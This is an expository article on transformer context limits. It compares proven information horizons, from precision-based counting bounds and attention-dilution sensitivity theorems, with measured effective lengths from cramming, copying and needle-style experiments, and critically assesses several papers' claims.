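# How Much of a Long Input a Transformer Can Use: Worst-Case Bounds and Observed Failure

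## Two kinds of limit on long inputs

Almost all current large language models are based on the transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, units as short as a character or as long as a word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once.

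In late 2026, context windows of about a million tokens are common. OpenAI's *Models* lists 1.05 million for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and for three smaller models. That figure covers both input and output; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives maximums of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, up from 200,000 for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Google sets the input limit of its Gemini 4 models at 1,048,576. xAI's *grok-4.6* lists a smaller window of 500,000. By Google's conversion, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words, or several long novels.

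These figures describe how much text a model will accept, but not how much of that text can affect the answer. Researchers have studied the second question in two ways. Some prove theorems about the architecture that establish a length or an amount of information beyond which further input makes almost no difference to the output. Others give models increasingly long tasks and record where accuracy drops. Some of the proven limits are at lengths no computer could process, while accuracy on some simple tasks drops within a few hundred tokens. Comparing the two kinds of limit requires a basic account of how a model turns a prompt into an answer.

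### From prompt to next token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", the model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers called the token's embedding. It also supplies positional information so that word order affects the output.

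The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For position $i$, an attention head computes an attention score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ at or before $i$, using the current vectors at the two positions and the positional information. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

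$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{w \le i} e^{s_{iw}}}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, and the layer adds the result to the vector at position $i$. Then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately, and normalisation steps keep the numbers within a bounded range.

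Since the weights sum to 1, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others, and a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens. The final step is also a bottleneck, because the choice of the next token usually depends only on the vector at the last position after the last layer. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) builds its analysis around this vector for that reason. Even with a million tokens of input, any information that affects the choice must have reached that vector. The model multiplies the vector by a second table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the simplest rule, it picks the highest-scoring token, appends it to the prompt and runs again. The new last position can draw afresh on everything before it.

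### Margin and precision

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, mapped that final choice for Qwen-2, a small open model. They took a plane through the space of last vectors and coloured each point by its most probable next token. "The quick brown fox" falls in the region of "jumps", "https://" in the region of "www", and "In a distant future" in the region of the comma. The margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen token and the runner-up, and it shrinks to zero at the border between two regions. A change in the last vector alters the choice only if it moves the vector across a border, so a small change has no visible effect when the margin is wide.

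Precision is the smallest difference between two internal values that the model's arithmetic preserves. Computers store numbers with limited digits, and language models often use short formats such as bf16, which has 16 bits per number. If the last vectors of two prompts round to the same stored numbers, the model gives both prompts the same next-token scores. Meyer and colleagues idealise this as a uniform grid, dividing the space into cubes of side $\varepsilon$ and assuming that the transformer gives the same output everywhere inside a cube. Actual number formats are less regular. In bf16, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 1 apart between 128 and 256.

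### Information horizon and effective length

An information horizon is an input length, or an amount of input information, beyond which further input provably cannot change the output by more than a given amount. An effective length is the longest input length at which a model reaches a given accuracy on a given task.

A toy model with a single attention head is enough to separate the two kinds of limit. The model has to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains a 0. The head gives every token the same score, so each of the $n$ tokens has weight $1/n$ and the head outputs the average of the string. The arithmetic keeps three decimal places. A string of 1s with a single 0 in it has an average of $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.990 at 100 tokens and 0.999 at 1,000. Above 2,000 tokens it rounds to 1.000, the same as the average of a string with no 0, so nothing after the head can distinguish the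 two strings. The information horizon for this pair of strings is therefore 2,000 tokens, and it follows from the weights and the rounding alone.

Suppose the toy learned from short strings to report a 0 whenever the stored average is 0.990 or lower. This rule works up to 105 tokens. At 106 the average rounds to 0.991 and the toy misses the 0, so its effective length on this task is 105 if we require perfect accuracy. From 106 to 1,999 tokens, the information is still in the stored average, but the learned rule does not detect the 0. A cut-off of 0.999 would raise the effective length to 1,999 with the same head and rounding, but no cut-off would raise it to 2,001.

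The effective length depends on the task. If the toy model has to report whether a string is 60% ones or 40% ones, it can answer correctly at a million tokens, because the answer doesn't depend on any single token. The 2,000-token horizon therefore guarantees failure only on tasks that require the distinction the model loses at that length.

The measured limit also depends on the success rate required. Meyer and colleagues tested how long a text a model could reproduce from a specially optimised prompt, and summarised each series of trials by the length at which a curve fitted to the success rate crosses 50%. A 95% threshold would give a shorter length from the same trials.

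### What a bound rules out, and what a failure proves

A proven horizon is an upper bound on how much of an input a transformer can use. It rules out success beyond a certain length on tasks that need the lost information, but it doesn't show that the model succeeds at shorter lengths. The same theorem can apply to a trained transformer and to one with random weights, which solves nothing at any length. Showing that a model can use 10,000 tokens requires a test in which it does so.

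A model may fail a test that its architecture allows it to pass, so a failure is weak evidence of an architectural limit. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a 2024 Google model, a string of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last element. The model started to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 elements. Performance improved considerably when they added a hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 and that the model should check carefully. It also seemed to improve when they replaced the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros. Barbero and colleagues argue that a loss of information inside the network explains these effects of wording and content as well as the original failure. They may be right about the original prompt, but if a hint can restore the correct answer, the failure is not evidence that the architecture is unable to report the last of 300 elements.

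Reliable success at some length, by contrast, does settle that the model can do the task at that length, at least for inputs of the kind tested. For a task that needs the information in question, this puts three lengths in order:

$$\text{effective length} \;\le\; \text{greatest length attainable} \;\le\; \text{information horizon}$$

Experiments measure the left-hand value, and theorems give the right-hand one. Nobody directly observes the middle value, which is what the model could reach with the best prompt and training. The outer two values can be far apart without contradicting each other, and a wide gap does not by itself show which is closer to the middle value.

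### Every input, some inputs, most outputs

Bounds also differ in whether they hold for every input or only for some. In the toy model, replacing one token in any 3,000-token string changes the unrounded average by at most 1/3,000. But the model confuses only some pairs of these strings. It cannot separate a string with no 0s from a string with one, because both averages round to 1.000. It can separate a string with one 0 from a string with two, because their averages, 0.99967 and 0.99933, round to 1.000 and 0.999. A proof that a model must confuse some pair of long inputs therefore doesn't show that it confuses any particular pair.

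The central theorem of Barbero and colleagues applies to pairs of sequences in which the second is the first with its last token repeated. If positional information fades with distance, the model's vectors for the last tokens of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. The theorem doesn't cover two versions of a contract that differ in one clause on page 40, so another argument is needed to establish whether a model can tell them apart.

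Meyer and colleagues call an output sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it. They prove that beyond a certain output length some sequences are inaccessible, and that the accessible share then falls exponentially with length. The result covers every possible prompt but does not identify any inaccessible sequence. A tiny accessible share could still include the meaningful sequences. For example, there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and one in a million of them would be enough to include every ten-letter word in English. Meyer and colleagues found that models could reproduce longer passages from books than random strings of tokens, given optimised prompts of the same size.

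### Loose bounds and vacuous bounds

A worst-case bound is a limit proved for every input, or every model, that meets stated assumptions. It must hold even in the most favourable case they allow, so ordinary cases can fall well short of it.

A hall with 100 square metres of floor holds at most 1,000 people, since a standing adult covers at least a tenth of a square metre. If tables and fire rules limit entry to 120, this bound is loose by a factor of about eight, but it is still useful because it rules out a crowd of 5,000. The world's population is also an upper bound, but it is vacuous for anyone planning an event because it rules out no crowd size they would consider.

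The relevant input lengths for a language model run up to its context window, or to the longest input a user could practically process. Meyer and colleagues give a bound for prompts of a fixed length that, in its basic form, is roughly 8 to 20 times the measured value. Their bound for prompts of any length grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in a token's vector, which is in the hundreds or thousands, so it is far outside the relevant range. Both bounds are valid under their assumptions, but only the first has much to do with what a user might observe.

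### One pass, written reasoning and external memory

The toy model answers in one pass, and many bounds also apply to a single pass, in which the model takes a prompt and outputs one set of next-token scores. Current models often write intermediate steps before they answer. Each written token is added to the input, so the limit applies to each pass separately, and each pass has a different input. To count 500 items in one pass, a model needs a single vector that reflects all of them. If it writes a running total, it needs only the last total and the next item at each step.

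How much this helps is disputed. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers did substantially better when they could generate intermediate tokens in proportion to the input's length. But they argue that the inability they prove persists even with written reasoning, because it comes from the architecture and its limited precision. Meyer and colleagues' bounds also hold with unlimited computation time. They count the prompts that a model can distinguish. If rounding erases the difference between two prompts at the outset, no amount of reasoning can recover it, because the model computes that reasoning from the prompt.

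External memory lets a model avoid the bound on a single long pass. A file can preserve a detail exactly and indefinitely, and the model can load it near the end of a short prompt, where that bound does not apply. Anthropic, describing its own product, reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks and improves its work with its own notes. It also reports that access to stored files in the card game Slay the Spire raised the model's performance three times as much as it did for the earlier Opus 4.8. A system that relies on files depends on whether the model wrote down the right detail and opens the right file. Barbero and colleagues point to a related weakness in tools generally. The model often has to copy part of its input into the tool, and if it copies unreliably, the tool starts from the wrong data.

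## Bounds from counting distinguishable inputs

Under greedy decoding, a transformer always gives the same output for the same prompt, so it cannot produce more different outputs than there are prompts it can distinguish. If rounding makes the number of distinguishable prompts finite, the number of possible outputs is finite too. The number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the transformer cannot produce most long sequences from any prompt. Meyer and colleagues use this argument to derive two limits on output length. With typical values, the limit for prompts of a fixed length is a few hundred tokens per prompt vector, and the limit for prompts of any length is a number with more than 3,000 digits.

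### Prompts of a fixed length

The first count covers soft prompts, each of which is a list of $m$ vectors given to the model in place of token embeddings. These vectors can take any values, whereas an ordinary prompt can use only the vectors in the model's embedding table. Every ordinary prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, so an upper limit for soft prompts also holds for ordinary ones.

Each vector has $d$ coordinates, so a prompt of $m$ vectors is a point in a space with $dm$ coordinates. Meyer and colleagues assume that every coordinate lies between $-r$ and $r$. In the proof, they count an output sequence as accessible only if some prompt is the centre of a cube in which every prompt produces that output. The cube's side is the model's precision, $\varepsilon$. Cubes for different outputs cannot overlap, because greedy decoding gives each prompt only one output.

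It remains to ask how many cubes fit. Their centres lie in a region of side $2r$, so the cubes themselves lie in a region of side $2r + \varepsilon$. Dividing the volume of that region by the volume of one cube gives an upper limit on the packing number, the largest number of cubes that fit without overlapping:

$$\left(\frac{2r+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm} = \left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

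A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens has $|V|^n$ sequences of length $n$. Once that number exceeds the number of cubes, some sequences are inaccessible. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the threshold:

$$n > \left(d\,\frac{\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln|V|}\right) m$$

The expression in brackets is the slope, the number of output tokens that each prompt vector adds to the threshold. For a model with $d = 1{,}000$, $2r/\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the slope is about 600, since $\ln 1{,}001 \approx 6.91$ and $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.51$. Counting bits gives the same figure. A coordinate with about 1,000 distinguishable values holds about 10 bits, so a vector holds about 10,000 bits, enough to specify about 600 tokens at 16.6 bits each.

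Each token above the threshold divides the largest possible accessible share by 100,000. From a single vector, fewer than one in $10^{49}$ of the 610-token sequences can be accessible. The slope is proportional to $d$ but depends only logarithmically on the other quantities. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds 60 tokens per vector, so a rough estimate of the precision is enough.

For ordinary text, a simpler count gives a much lower limit. There are only $100{,}000^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens, so they can produce at most $100{,}000^m$ outputs. This lowers the slope from 600 to 1 without any assumption about rounding. The formula is more useful for systems that work with free vectors, such as the models Meyer and colleagues mention that compress a long context into a short list of vectors. For these models, it shows how the list has to grow with the context.

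"Inaccessible" also means less than Meyer and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that no inference strategy can make the model generate an inaccessible sequence. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities can occasionally produce any sequence. The proof does imply that such sampling cannot produce an inaccessible sequence more than half the time. If it did, every token in the sequence would have a probability above 50% at its step, and greedy decoding would produce the sequence too.

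### Cramming text into a few vectors

Meyer and colleagues test the slope with cramming, a procedure they take from Kuratov and colleagues. They freeze a model's weights and choose a target text of $n$ tokens. An optimiser then adjusts the $m$ vectors of a soft prompt for 3,000 steps to make the target as probable as possible. Finally, the model generates $n$ tokens greedily from the optimised prompt, and the trial succeeds only if every token matches the target.

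They tested 20 targets for each combination of $n$ and $m$, with $m$ from 1 to 5. Some targets were passages from PG19, a collection of books, and others were strings of tokens drawn at random from part of the vocabulary. The models came from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families and had between 160 million and 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For a given $m$, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The length at which it fell to 50% grew almost in proportion to $m$. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a straight line fitted these lengths with $R^2$ of 0.999 for book text and 0.995 for random strings, where 1 is a perfect fit, though each line was fitted to only five values of $m$. The models probably reproduced longer book passages than random strings because natural text is partly predictable, so the prompt has less to store.

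Meyer and colleagues list the measured slopes for book text in their conference slides. The table compares these slopes with the bound, calculated here from the paper's values of $d$, $r$ and $|V|$ and its precision, $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}024$.

| Model | Coordinates per vector | Bound on slope | Measured slope | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 840 | 90 | 9.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1,100 | 111 | 9.8 |
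| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 2,230 | 261 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 896 | 1,000 | 71 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2,048 | 1,970 | 138 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 640 | 510 | 45 | 11.5 |

The slides swap the Llama and Gemma slopes, but only the order shown here reproduces the published ratios. For Pythia-1B, the bound divided by the slope is 8.5, not the published 7.8. The slides also plot a fitted line for that model with a slope of 137, about half the value in their table, which would make the ratio about 16. That line may come from random strings.

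In the abstract, Meyer and colleagues describe the bound as tight up to a factor of less than 10. The basic form derived above fits that description for the three Pythia models but not for the other four. Refining the bound by measuring the space the model's vectors actually occupy lowers the ratios to between 4.6 and 10.8, but two of the seven models are still above 10. It would be fair to describe the refined bound as tight up to a factor of around 10. Even the basic bound is fairly tight for a worst-case result that uses so little information about the model.

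The ratios also compare a bound that covers all sequences over the whole vocabulary with slopes measured on book text, which makes up a tiny share of those sequences. Restricting the count to plausible English would make the ratios larger, because the same number of distinguishable prompts would allow longer texts. Using the slopes measured on random strings, which are closer to what the theorem covers, would also make the ratios larger, because those slopes were lower.

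Most of the bound comes from the number of coordinates. If each coordinate is a 16-bit number, a Pythia-160M vector holds 12,288 bits. One token from its vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so a vector can specify at most 787 tokens. This count doesn't use geometry and is slightly below the 840 in the table. Yet the number of coordinates doesn't determine the measured slope. Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2 1B both have 2,048 coordinates, and their bounds differ by about 13%, but Pythia-1B's measured slope is almost twice as high. Something the bound leaves out, such as training, must account for most of that difference.

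A failed trial shows only that the optimiser didn't find a suitable prompt in 3,000 steps, so the greatest attainable slope may be well above the measured one. For Pythia-1B, the greatest slope is between about 261 and 2,230 tokens per vector. Success also drops sharply at lengths where the theorem still allows every sequence to be accessible. Meyer and colleagues present this drop as the exponential decay they predicted, but that decay need not begin until the text is 8 to 20 times longer. The experiment supports the linear growth and the rough size of the limit, but it doesn't explain why success drops where it does.

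### Prompts of any length

The fixed-length threshold rises with every vector added to the prompt, so it sets no final limit. To find one, Meyer and colleagues treat the prompt as a probability distribution over vectors. In a transformer without positional information, duplicating every vector in the prompt halves each attention weight but doubles the number of copies, so the weighted average stays the same. Only each vector's share of the prompt matters, so three copies of A and one of B have the same effect as 300 copies of A and 100 of B. An extra coordinate that records each token's relative position can restore word order.

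The Wasserstein distance now makes prompts of different lengths comparable. For $q = 1$, it is the smallest average distance that the shares of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Higher values of $q$ give more weight to long moves. Replacing one token in a prompt of $m$ tokens moves a share of $1/m$ over a distance of at most $2r$, so for $q = 1$ it changes the prompt by at most $2r/m$.

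The theorem needs the assumption that a transformer has finite Wasserstein precision. This means that all prompts, of every length, fall into a finite number of groups. Each prompt in a group is within $\varepsilon$ of a reference prompt, and the model gives the same output for the whole group. Under this assumption some sequences are inaccessible from a prompt of any length once

$$n > \left(1+\frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}\,\frac{\ln\!\left(e+e\,(2r/\varepsilon)^q\right)}{\ln|V|}$$

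Here $d$ is an exponent, whereas in the previous bound it was a factor. The first term is roughly the number of cells of width $\varepsilon/2$ in the space of a single vector, and a distribution can assign each cell its own share. For the model with $d = 1{,}000$, $2r/\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, $|V| = 100{,}000$ and $q = 1$, the first term is $2{,}001^{1{,}000}$, or about $10^{3301}$, and the second is $7.91/11.51$, or about 0.69. The threshold is therefore about $10^{3301}$ tokens, while current models have a context window of about $10^6$ tokens.

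The paper is inconsistent about the constant. The formula above comes from a corollary, but the theorem behind it has $2r/\varepsilon$ instead of $4r/\varepsilon$, which would lower the threshold to about $10^{3000}$. The lemma in the appendix, restated for the right distance, gives $8r/\varepsilon$ and a threshold of about $10^{3602}$. The corollary's constant follows from counting the groups of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover all prompts, which fits the assumption as stated. The choice makes no practical difference, because all three thresholds are too large to limit anything a computer could process.

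The assumption is harder to accept than ordinary rounding. In the example, replacing one token in a 10,000-token document moves the prompt by at most a tenth of $\varepsilon$, so the output can change only if the prompt moves into another group. A model that correctly reads a figure out of such a document, whatever the figure is, has to distinguish prompts that differ only in that figure. Attention makes this possible, because a high enough score can give one token most of the weight. For such a model, the Wasserstein precision would have to be much finer than in the example, which raises the threshold further.

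Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that finite Wasserstein precision does not follow from ordinary finite precision. They argue that it is plausible because small errors spread over many vectors can add up to a large total that the model does not detect. They also offer an alternative assumption that they consider much weaker, which is that a transformer cannot distinguish two prompts if deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens turns one into the other. They call this trivially true for a fraction such as 0.001%. But 0.001% of a million tokens is ten tokens, enough for a password, and a model that can find the password in the full document can distinguish that document from a copy with the password deleted. With a fraction of 0.001% and the values of the worked example, the alternative leads to a threshold of about $10^{2699}$ tokens.

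### An earlier proof based on smoothness

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) made a similar counting argument a year earlier in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. Prompt tuning adapts a model to a task by optimising a soft prompt placed before the user's input while leaving the weights unchanged. The researchers asked how many input-output pairs a model can be taught with one soft prompt.

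This version does not rely on rounding. It uses the transformer's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference between two inputs. If two pre-prompts are closer than $\varepsilon/L$, their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which here stands for the error one is willing to accept in the output. A pre-prompt of $m_p$ vectors then offers at most $(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{dm_p}$ useful choices. Teaching $k$ pairs, each with an output of $m$ vectors, requires a choice among at least $(r/3\varepsilon)^{dmk}$ clearly different sets of outputs. Some of those sets are out of reach when

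$$mk > m_p\,\frac{\ln(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\ln(r/3\varepsilon)}$$

The number of pairs can therefore grow at most linearly with the length of the pre-prompt. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, instead derive an upper bound on the prompt length needed to memorise a finite dataset exactly.

A second theorem in the 2025 paper limits the number of pairs for pre-prompts of any length, but its dependence on the Lipschitz constant $L$ is a serious problem. For one attention head reading $n$ vectors, the best estimate of $L$ the paper cites grows with the square root of $n$. For 1,000 vectors, $L$ is at most about 100,000 if the weight matrices have norm 1 and the vectors have norm at most $r = 30$, which the paper gives as the order of the largest norm in the language model BERT-base. Under the same assumptions, an estimate that holds at every length contains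 the factor $e^{2r^2}$ and comes to about $10^{785}$. The theorem raises $L$ to the power $d$, the number of coordinates in each vector. BERT-base has 768, so with the estimate for every length, $L^d$ alone has about 600,000 digits. In 2026, Meyer and colleagues removed $L$ from the formula by switching to finite precision, but they had to add the Wasserstein assumption.

Meyer and colleagues present their 2025 result as the first formal proof of "performance degradation in transformers with extended contexts". Meyer (2026), in *Memorization and Expressivity in Transformers*, a summary of his doctoral research, also calls it the first rigorous explanation of this phenomenon. Work that the two papers themselves cite makes the claim hard to sustain in that form:

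- Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) had already proved that, for one-layer transformers under certain conditions, there are two input-output pairs that no pre-prompt of any length can teach.
- *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a lower bound on the number of soft-prompt tokens needed to memorise a dataset with a one-layer model.
- In 2024, Barbero and colleagues published their theorem on long inputs whose last vectors converge.
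- Huang and colleagues (2025) proved, under idealised assumptions, that transformers with absolute positional encodings cannot copy arbitrary sequences.

A narrower claim is easier to defend against these works. The 2025 theorem covers transformers with any number of layers and any weights, and its limit applies to pre-prompts of any length.

The word "degradation" is a bigger problem than "first". The theorem limits how much a pre-prompt can teach, but performance can level off at that limit without declining. A limit on total information also doesn't imply that a model will get worse at finding one fact as the surrounding text gets longer. Yet some of the experiments the paper sets out to explain concern that kind of decline, including one in *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024).

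In the same paper, Meyer and colleagues criticise the construction by Hu and colleagues as impractical. They calculate that it would need a pre-prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short pairs, and compare this with the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe. Their own 2026 threshold of $10^{3301}$ tokens also exceeds the number of atoms.

### The copying experiment

Cramming takes too much compute for long prompts, so Meyer and colleagues used copying to examine the limit for prompts of any length. They fine-tuned pretrained models to repeat random strings of up to 50 tokens, stopping when a model copied 50-token strings perfectly or after 10,000 steps. They then tested the models on longer strings that still fitted in the context window. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed from model to model. S-shaped curves fitted the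 results with a median $R^2$ of 0.95.

Meyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the linear growth seen in cramming eventually stops and that every transformer has a limit independent of prompt length. The experiment cannot show this, mainly because the failure occurs within the context window, thousands of orders of magnitude below the point where the theorem begins to rule anything out. The lowest length-independent threshold among the seven models in the table is about $10^{2972}$ tokens, for Gemma-3 270M, which has the shortest vectors. The fixed-length bound doesn't predict the failure either. In the worked example, a 60-token string supplies 60 prompt vectors, for which the bound allows outputs of up to 36,000 tokens.

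A successful copy proves that a string is accessible, but some other prompt might still produce a string that the model fails to copy. The cramming results, in which Pythia-1B could reproduce roughly 260 tokens of book text from a single optimised vector, suggest that long outputs are often accessible.

A more ordinary explanation is a failure of length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than those seen in training. A model trained only on strings of up to 50 tokens may learn a method that fails on longer ones, which would produce the same curve. Training the same models on strings of up to 100 or 200 tokens could separate the two explanations, because the limit should move if it is set by training but not if it is set by the architecture. The published experiment uses only one maximum training length.

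Meyer and colleagues are more cautious in discussing future work than in describing their experiment. They say they have not yet evaluated the length-independent theorem empirically and leave deriving lower bounds to later work.

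## Bounds from the dilution of a single token

The counting bounds limit how many prompts a model can distinguish in total, but not how much difference a single token can make. Another group of theorems limits that difference, starting from the fact that tokens share a fixed total of attention.

Competition alone doesn't force a token's weight down, because a high enough score can still win it almost everything. The theorems therefore also need a limit on the scores. Suppose that all the scores at a position lie between $-S$ and $S$. A token has the largest possible weight when its own score is $S$ and the other $n-1$ scores are $-S$:

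$$\alpha \le \frac{e^{S}}{e^{S}+(n-1)e^{-S}} \le \frac{e^{2S}}{n}$$

The spread, $2S$, is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. With a spread of 2, no token in a 1,000-token prompt can have more than 0.74% of the weight. With a spread of 20, $e^{2S}$ is about 485 million, so for any prompt with fewer tokens than that, the limit $e^{2S}/n$ is above 100% and doesn't restrict the weight.

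Such an $S$ exists for any transformer whose positional information stays within a fixed range. The vocabulary is finite, so the token embeddings have a maximum length. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, and the fixed weights of a layer can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. The vectors after every layer therefore have a maximum length that doesn't depend on how long the prompt is. The model computes the scores from pairs of these vectors, so the scores also have a maximum size that doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

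For a token to receive half the attention weight when the other $n-1$ tokens have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by $\ln(n-1)$. This spread is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million, and it grows by 2.3 with each tenfold increase in length.

### Attention over the whole input

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that, in an input of $n$ tokens, replacing one token other than the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most $C/n$, where the constant $C$ depends on the model's weights and its number of layers. The proof assumes that every position attends to the whole input, as in encoder models such as BERT.

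The argument goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the two inputs differ only in the vector at the replaced position. Every other position attends to that vector with a weight of order $1/n$, so after the first layer the vectors at those positions differ by order $1/n$. In the next layer, the difference at the replaced position may be large, but it is again multiplied by a weight of order $1/n$. The other positions also contribute order $1/n$ in total, because their vectors differ by that order and their weights add up to at most 1. The sum is therefore still of order $1/n$, with a larger constant.

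Hahn's proof compares the two averages as if both inputs had the same attention weights, but replacing a token also changes the scores that determine those weights. This gap is easy to repair because the replaced token's score may change a lot, but it receives only about $1/n$ of the weight, and the other scores change only by order $1/n$.

Hahn applied the bound to PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any one bit reverses the answer but barely changes the model's final vector, so its predictions for the two strings must converge as the strings get longer. In a version of the task where a string may end only after an even number of 1s, Hahn showed that the model's prediction error approaches that of a model that ignores the string. For strings of nested round and square brackets, the error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount,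 because the model cannot reliably predict which type of bracket to close.

These results limit the model's confidence but not its accuracy. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.01% has a poor error score but is still correct every time under greedy decoding. Hahn notes that proving a limit on accuracy for Boolean formulas would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. He also stresses that his results are asymptotic. For any maximum length, some transformer can handle every input up to that length perfectly, although its number of layers and heads or the size of its weights has to grow with the maximum. He therefore doesn't treat the results as conclusive evidence about practical systems.

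### Where the logarithms come from

In a decoder-only model, position $j$ attends only to the first $j$ tokens, so each of its attention weights is at most $e^{2S}/j$, not $e^{2S}/n$. Early positions therefore dilute a single token very little. With equal scores, the second position gives the first token half of its weight, and the third position gives it a third. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that Hahn's argument doesn't carry over directly, because changing the first token also substantially changes the next few vectors, and later positions attend to those as well.

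Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, worked out how much this adds. They define sensitivity as the largest change in the next-token scores, measured as the length of the difference vector, when one token other than the last is different. For a decoder-only transformer with $L$ layers, they prove that

$$\text{sensitivity} \le C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

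where $C$ depends on the model but not on the prompt. Their transformer uses rotary positional encoding, a common method that rotates vectors by an angle depending on position. It has no layer normalisation and computes with exact numbers.

Suppose that the first token changes. After one layer, the vector at position $j$ has changed by an amount proportional to $1/j$. In the second layer, position $j$ gathers the changes at all the positions before it, each with a weight of order $1/j$:

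$$\frac{1}{j}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1j\right)\approx\frac{\ln j}{j}$$

The sum in brackets is 7.5 at 1,000 tokens and 14.4 at a million. The third layer sums changes of size $(\ln w)/w$ over the earlier positions $w$, which gives about $(\ln j)^2/2$. Each layer after the first therefore contributes one logarithmic factor. Under Hahn's assumption no logarithm appears, because each term in the sum is about $1/n$ and the $n$ terms add up to a constant. Qiao and colleagues also include the new token's effect on the attention weights, which is of the same order.

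Replacing $K$ tokens multiplies the bound by at most $K$.

### A transformer that attains the bound

Qiao and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor by constructing a transformer that attains it. The vocabulary includes tokens a and b, and the embedding of b is zero. Each layer has one head, which gives every token up to the current position the same score, and the layer only adds the resulting average to the current vector. They compare a prompt of all b's with one that is identical except that its first token is a. The all-b prompt gives zeros throughout. In the other prompt, every vector is zero or a positive multiple of the embedding of a, so no contributions cancel. For long inputs, the difference between the two outputs therefore shrinks in proportion to $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, the slowest rate the theorem allows.

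"Tight" here means that no theorem covering every transformer of this type can have a smaller power of the logarithm. It doesn't mean that trained models come close to the bound. The construction spreads attention evenly in every layer, discards nothing, and is most sensitive to the start of the prompt. By contrast, when Pasten and colleagues flipped symbols in a string of 190 zeros, the trained models they tested reacted most to flips near the end and hardly at all to flips near the start.

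The construction also shows that a single token need not become diluted in a deep model. With one layer, the first token of a million-token prompt accounts for one two-millionth of the difference between the model's outputs on a prompt of all a's and a prompt of all b's. With 32 layers, it accounts for about 60%, by a calculation from the construction's recurrence. The first token is part of every average, so repeated averaging shifts weight towards it. At this depth, its share doesn't fall to 10% until the prompt has about 4 billion tokens.

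### From sensitivity to a horizon

When the margin is $m$, the model's choice changes only if the two leading scores move by a total of $m$ relative to each other, so at least one of them must change by $m/2$ or more. The information horizon for a single token is therefore the length beyond which the sensitivity bound stays below $m/2$. This calculation treats $m$ as fixed, but the sensitivity theorem allows the margin to shrink with length, which would move the horizon further out.

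Suppose a one-layer transformer has a head with a spread of 20 and an output between 0 and 1, and that the output must change by 0.1 to affect the answer. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, no token has a weight above $e^{20}/n$, which falls below 0.1 when $n$ exceeds 4.85 billion. Beyond that length, no single token can change the answer. This limit is almost 5,000 times as long as a context window of a million tokens. A spread of 10 would reduce it to about 220,000 tokens, well inside the window, and a spread of 30 would raise it to about 107 trillion. The theorem therefore gives no usable limit, even for one layer, unless the spread has been measured.

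For deeper models the logarithms dominate. The table gives values of $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, which is the bound with $C$ set to 1.

| Layers | Length at which the bound peaks | Bound at a million tokens | Length beyond which it stays below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.003 | 93 |
| 8 | 1,100 | 96 | 2.1 billion |
| 16 | 3.3 million | $1.3\times10^{11}$ | $7\times10^{26}$ |
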